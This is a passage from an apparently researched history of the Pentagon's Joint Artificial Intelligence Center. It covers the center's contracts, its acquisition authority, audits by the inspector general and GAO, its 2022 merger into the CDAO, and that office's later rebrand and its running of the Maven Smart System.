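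There is little sign that components used them. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, a page on the commercial contract-tracking site HigherGov, showed no money committed as of around April 2025, 65% of the way through the five-year ordering period. This is weak evidence, because the page lists a ceiling of $15 million and so may cover only one supplier's agreement.

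The data-readiness agreements covered work like correcting the repair unit's fault codes and included standard terms to make sure the government owned the prepared data. The JAIC asked for bids in spring 2021, and Defense News' *Pentagon taps LMI for AI data deal* (2022) named two of the winners, LMI and MORSE Corp, the following March. Sweetspot's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID)*, a page on another contract-tracking site, lists a single order.

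That is probably the order in HigherGov's *CDAO* (2025), which went to ByteCubed in June 2025 and had a reported value of $35.4 million. If so, the first order came more than three years after the awards. The customer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the JAIC's successor, and the order was apparently for the AI and Data Acceleration initiative. The agreements were meant to let other parts of the department buy help for themselves, but there is no good evidence that they did.

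The Tradewind service was meant to bring military users together with companies and universities, especially companies that had never worked for the department. On January 20, 2021, the Army, acting for the JAIC, awarded the nonprofit Indiana Innovation Institute an agreement to set it up (JAIC, 2021). Inside INdiana Business' *IN3 Awarded DoD Contract for AI Technologies* put the initial funding at $2.5 million, followed by $2.6 million for a website and portal.

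Tradewind was meant to get from a stated need to a signed prototype agreement in 30 to 60 days. It would use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from some federal purchasing rules and let the two sides negotiate terms for each project. It would also offer templates for difficult questions such as who owns an algorithm or its training data. In November 2021 a JAIC official expected Tradewind to be working by January 2022.

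### The JAIC's own power to buy

The JAIC relied on other agencies to sign its contracts. The Defense Information Systems Agency helped award the Deloitte order, and an Army contracting office in Rock Island, Illinois, handled Tradewind and the testing agreements. C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center* (2020) reported that the center had no acquisition authority until the end of 2020.

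Section 808 of the fiscal 2021 defense act required the secretary of defense to give the JAIC's director the purchasing powers of an agency head, within limits. The director would have an acquisition executive and at least ten full-time staff, all drawn from people already in the department. The secretary first had to send Congress a plan and wait 30 days. By March 15, 2022, the secretary also had to demonstrate something the JAIC had delivered with the new authority. The authority would expire on October 1, 2025.

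The act also capped new contracts at $75 million for "each of" the five fiscal years from 2021 to 2025, which could have allowed $375 million in total. AGORA's *Acquisition authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* and Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* both reproduce this wording. GAO, however, described the cap as "up to a total of $75 million through fiscal year 2025".

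The difference matters for judging how much independence Congress gave the center. A total of $75 million would have been too little for another contract the size of Deloitte's. As a yearly limit, it equaled about 27% of the JAIC's fiscal 2021 budget, though it brought no extra money. The JAIC was slow to build the staff to use its acquisition authority. GAO reported that the center expected its new Acquisition Directorate to be operating by March 2022, when the demonstration for Congress was due.

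## Did it work, and what did auditors and critics say?

In 2019 RAND urged the JAIC to adopt measures of success. Two years later GAO found that the center was still developing them, so nobody can say directly how much AI the JAIC 2.0 effort brought into use. The best evidence comes from two audits, Groen's remarks and a few outside critics. Much of the criticism was about the JAIC before it changed course, or about the department as a whole.

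### The inspector general's audit, June 2020

The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) published the first audit, *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020). It describes the JAIC as of March 2020, the month of its first realignment, so its findings are about the early center. The auditors had planned to look for gaps in the department's rules for AI, but changed their objective when they found no department-wide framework to examine. They interviewed officials in four services and two other defense organizations, asked 23 components for lists of AI projects, and drew on RAND's study.

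Congress had told the department to define AI by August 2019. The auditors found that each organization they visited used a different definition, and that people in the same organization could disagree. At an Air Force laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used algorithms and autonomous technology. The project's manager said it was not AI because the missiles flew in preset formations.

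Without a definition, nobody could count the projects reliably. The auditors compared the lists they collected in 2019 with one that a Pentagon cost-analysis office had begun compiling a year earlier. The older list included projects that had ended, and nobody was keeping it up to date. Jack Shanahan's figure of 511 projects for fiscal 2018 may have come from the same effort, and it deserves some caution whether or not it did.

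The JAIC also missed a March 2020 deadline for its governance framework, the rules and standards for AI across the department. JAIC officials said they had lacked the authority to coordinate other components' work until October 2019, when the deputy secretary formally designated their director as the senior official for AI. That helps explain the late start, though Shanahan had told senators in March 2019 that he had the authority he needed. Staffing was also a problem, because the center had filled its first 27 positions with people on loan for up to six months. It put its early effort into hiring permanent staff, starting mission initiatives and adopting ethical principles.

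The auditors also found an example of the duplication that Groen later complained about. The Marine Corps was developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide, while the Army was using data analytics for suicide prevention. The auditors thought the two could work together on one tool. The JAIC's own health team was also building a suicide-prevention dashboard. Nobody estimated the cost of the overlap, but a central office could have saved some effort by putting these teams in touch.

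Other findings concerned security at four components and two contractors, not the JAIC. The auditors found that these organizations did not consistently enforce strong passwords, scan for viruses or watch their networks for unusual activity.

Deasy, replying for the JAIC, agreed to most of the recommendations, including a twice-yearly review of AI projects and a strategy for collaboration. But he said the report did not fully reflect what the center had done over the past year. He resisted the call for a new definition of AI because a steering group had already adopted the one in the department's 2018 AI strategy. He also cited RAND's view that enforcing a single definition would probably be neither feasible nor helpful. The auditors answered that nobody had told the components about the steering group's decision. GAO later cited a March 4, 2020 memo announcing the decision to the heads of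 the military departments, so the news may have gone out just as the auditors were finishing.

The two watchdogs also differ on the Joint Common Foundation. The inspector general wrote that by March 2020 the JAIC had taken no steps toward a central repository of data and tools, but GAO dates the start of work on the platform to 2019. Perhaps the JAIC had plans but had not yet done anything the inspector general would count as a step.

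A JAIC spokesman told C4ISRNET that the center had "already begun implementing a framework" to deal with the findings. In July 2021 officials told GAO that they had closed or resolved the recommendations on governance. DoD OIG considers a recommendation resolved when managers propose an acceptable fix, and closed once auditors have verified the fix. It lists only three recommendations from the audit as still open, all about the services' security controls.

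The JAIC had evidently satisfied the auditors, but confusion over definitions continued. In a 2021 GAO survey, only 24% of respondents said they used the definition in the department's strategy. Half used a different one, from a 2020 law.

### Groen's doubts, April 2021

At a Pentagon briefing on April 9, 2021, a FedScoop reporter asked Groen how the move to JAIC 2.0 was going. According to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Groen said the center had been "fairly successful" at broad enablement. He described his staff as "archivists of best practice" who learned how one agency had handled a problem and shared that with another agency facing a similar one. He then raised the question of whether JAIC 2.0 was enough, and said "sometimes I lay awake at night and say the answer's no". FedScoop left out the "sometimes", which made his answer sound firmer than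 it was.

Groen worried that the department was not moving fast enough to connect systems that its parts had built separately, make data visible to everyone who needed it, or bring in new technology. The services had platforms for developing AI, but he also wanted a connected network of platforms, which did not yet exist, to run the finished AI that a command would rely on every day.

Groen was judging his own strategy, only six months after announcing it and about a month after the Joint Common Foundation opened. Still, his doubts were mostly about whether the rest of the department would change, the part the JAIC controlled least.

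Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, spoke beside him as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress. Work criticized the department as a whole, which the commission thought was moving too slowly. The commission supported the JAIC's new role and wanted to make the center the department's "AI accelerator". It also proposed a shared platform somewhat broader than the Joint Common Foundation, and an AI development team at every combatant command.

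But Work did not think offers of help would be enough. He wanted the department's leaders to set a direction, penalize organizations that ignored it and give more resources to those that followed it. He had once favored a stricter approach modeled on the Navy's nuclear reactor program, in which one office sets standards that nobody else can change. By 2021 he preferred the commission's plan. Groen could not think of any of the commission's recommendations that he disagreed with, and said the department was already acting on about half of the hundred or so that concerned it.

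### GAO's survey and findings, March 2022

GAO's audit is the most useful assessment of JAIC 2.0, because the auditors gathered most of their evidence after Groen had changed the center's direction. They surveyed 61 people in 39 organizations that helped oversee or manage the department's AI, and 54 replied between June and October 2021. The respondents were officials answering for their organizations, and few are likely to have used the JAIC's tools themselves. Their answers are better evidence of how well the offices worked together than of what they achieved.

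Twelve of the 39 organizations named the Joint Common Foundation as one of their most important collaborations with the JAIC, which was encouraging for such a new platform. But it still had only a handful of projects, so some of the 12 probably valued its promise, or their discussions with the JAIC, more than anything they had built on it.

Respondents reported 101 working relationships with the JAIC and rated 49% of them in the lower half of a four-point scale, meaning they collaborated only a little or to some extent. GAO took this as a sign that the center could do better. But 55% of all relationships in the survey fell in the lower half, so the JAIC seems to have been slightly better connected than most AI offices in the department.

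GAO also found that the department only partly followed each of seven good practices for collaboration. The department had not fully defined the JAIC's role in governing AI, or decided which components had to work with the center and which would have to use the Joint Common Foundation. Respondents from 20 organizations said that unclear roles made collaboration harder. One intelligence official said that the services and agencies had poor attendance at the JAIC's subcommittees because the subcommittees were still getting organized. All four intelligence agencies that replied said that classification or data-sharing rules hindered collaboration.

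The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. It promised to act on four of them, including a plan for the platform and clear roles for each component, once the JAIC's successor was fully operating. The JAIC therefore closed before anyone had decided who had to use its main service.

### Why persuasion was slow

This mattered more to an enabling office than it would have to a product shop. To deliver the helicopter model, the JAIC needed only one regiment to cooperate. A shared platform becomes valuable only after many organizations have contributed data and tools, and the first to join must clean and share their data while the platform still offers them little. A service that already has its own platform also gives up some control by joining. An office that can order everyone to join can get past this stage, but the JAIC had to make the platform worthwhile for each component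 in turn, because the 2018 memo only "highly encouraged" components to work with the center.

Before he retired, Shanahan said the JAIC needed commanders "knocking at our door" because they could not do without the center, C4ISRNET reported.

The data platform Advana had stronger backing. In May 2021 the deputy secretary made it the single official source of data and analysis for the department's leaders, and required components to get approval for any other platform of that kind. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users, according to Defense One (2025). The order evidently helped, but the main reason was probably that Advana was useful for everyday work in logistics, contracting and finance. Even with the order in place, the inspector general criticized parts of the military in July 2022 for adopting Advana too slowly.

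The JAIC received one real power in September 2021, when the deputy secretary authorized its director to find, use and share other components' data and models. This came almost three months after Congress's deadline. The JAIC then had little more than four months before its successor started work.

### Critics outside the government

Few outside critics seem to have judged JAIC 2.0 itself. In March 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, assessed the center's whole history in CFR's *Why DoD’s New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*. They thought the JAIC had too many jobs. Advising the department, funding research and building tools left it "arguably not policy-focused enough to lead on policy" and not technical enough to lead on developing algorithms. In their view, it also lacked the authority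 to make the services adopt AI.

The complaint that the JAIC had too many jobs fits JAIC 2.0 at least as well as the earlier center, because Groen added services without giving up products. Horowitz and Kahn also cited a count by the company Govini, which found that 15 separate departments and organizations funded AI or related work in fiscal 2021, often without formal coordination. That year covered most of Groen's first year as director. But they credited the JAIC with putting AI on the department's agenda and improving its staff's understanding of data, and they thought this success made a separate AI center less necessary.

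The team led by Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, ran Platform One, which helped the JAIC develop the Joint Common Foundation. He resigned in September 2021, and Nextgov's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* (2021) reported that he blamed poor funding and the department's bureaucracy for leaving his office "unempowered to fix basic IT issues". A month later he warned in The Washington Times (2021) that the United States was losing the AI race with China. He was criticizing the department and the government, but his experience suggests that the JAIC was not the only technical office with too little power.

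### The merger that ended the JAIC

On December 8, 2021, the deputy secretary ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) to oversee the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team that provides quick technical help. A senior defense official told reporters that the three would build "a tech stack that lets us integrate data, software and AI", meaning a set of connected tools.

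JAIC officials at first described the order as a change in reporting lines, but it soon became a merger that also included the Advana team. Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS* (2022) reported that the JAIC would cease to exist as an independent body on June 1, 2022, and that its staff would stay but be spread across the new office. Groen's version of JAIC 2.0 had lasted about 19 months. Groen announced his retirement, and Craig Martell, a former executive at the ride-hailing company Lyft who had never worked in the Pentagon, became the first permanent CDAO.

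The official reasons for the merger resembled Groen's own complaint about stovepipes and did not amount to a finding that enablement had failed. This time the JAIC was one of the stovepipes, since AI depends on data and another office was in charge of data. Martell (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the merger had combined the "authorities and resources" of separate organizations. Horowitz and Kahn supported it for similar reasons, but worried that without an independent AI center, future leaders might give AI less attention.

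### What happened to the platform

The Joint Common Foundation did not last long as a separate platform. In January 2023 officials told GAO that they had merged its key parts into Advana. In September 2025 the CDAO's office confirmed that the department had stopped supporting the foundation and developed alternatives, which it said users and programs across the department had adopted. The exact date support ended is unclear.

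GAO has followed up its seven recommendations since 2022 and considers six of them met.

| What GAO recommended | What the department did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies complete | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 | Closed |
| Review the strategy on a schedule | Set up an annual review in March 2024 | Closed |
| Plan the inventory of AI projects | Gave the White House budget office a roadmap | Closed |
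| Define outcomes and measure performance | Set goals in 2023 and a process for measures in 2024 | Closed |
| Plan the Joint Common Foundation and how users would join it | Produced a roadmap, then replaced the platform | Closed |
| Agree on common AI terms | Issued a lexicon in September 2023 | Closed |
| Define each component's role in working together on AI | Had not issued the directive by August 2025 | Open |

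The fifth result is a little odd because GAO had asked for a plan to bring people onto the platform, and the department met the request partly by dropping the platform. The seventh is more important. Nearly three and a half years after GAO's audit, and with a much larger office in charge, the department still had not written down who had to do what. The JAIC's lack of power cannot fully explain this.

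Advana's growth also strained the system, and in June 2024 the CDAO's office paused development to strengthen it, Defense One reported. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memo that uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, aimed to turn Advana into a "War Data Platform". That May, DoW OIG (2026) found weak controls over who could use Advana and what data came into it. Officials partly blamed high turnover and staff shortages, much as the early JAIC had.

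### The Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office said its existing programs would continue. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that these include the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. The JAIC never took over Project Maven, but its successor now runs this system. The military uses the system for command and control, following events on the battlefield and combining intelligence. Its use has grown quickly in 2026, and the department's leaders have ordered that it become a formal, long-term program.

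An office that grew out of the 2020 move away from products now runs the Pentagon's flagship AI software. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Groen never stopped making products, and the office that replaced his center openly made products as well as helping others adopt AI. Martell (2024) told Congress that the office had a "do and deliver" obligation, which it met with work ranging from joint experiments to interactive dashboards.

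The Maven Smart System also differs from a model for one regiment's engines in that a company built it and many parts of the military use it. It is closer to the "AI platforms, not apps" that the JAIC wanted in March 2020 than to the 30 small products that disappointed Groen. The present office therefore seems to combine the two roles, with more emphasis on running large shared systems than Groen had planned.

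It is harder to tell how much the office still helps other components build their own AI. Its website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. In November, Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell Vincent who was directing the Maven Smart System or how the office was organized.
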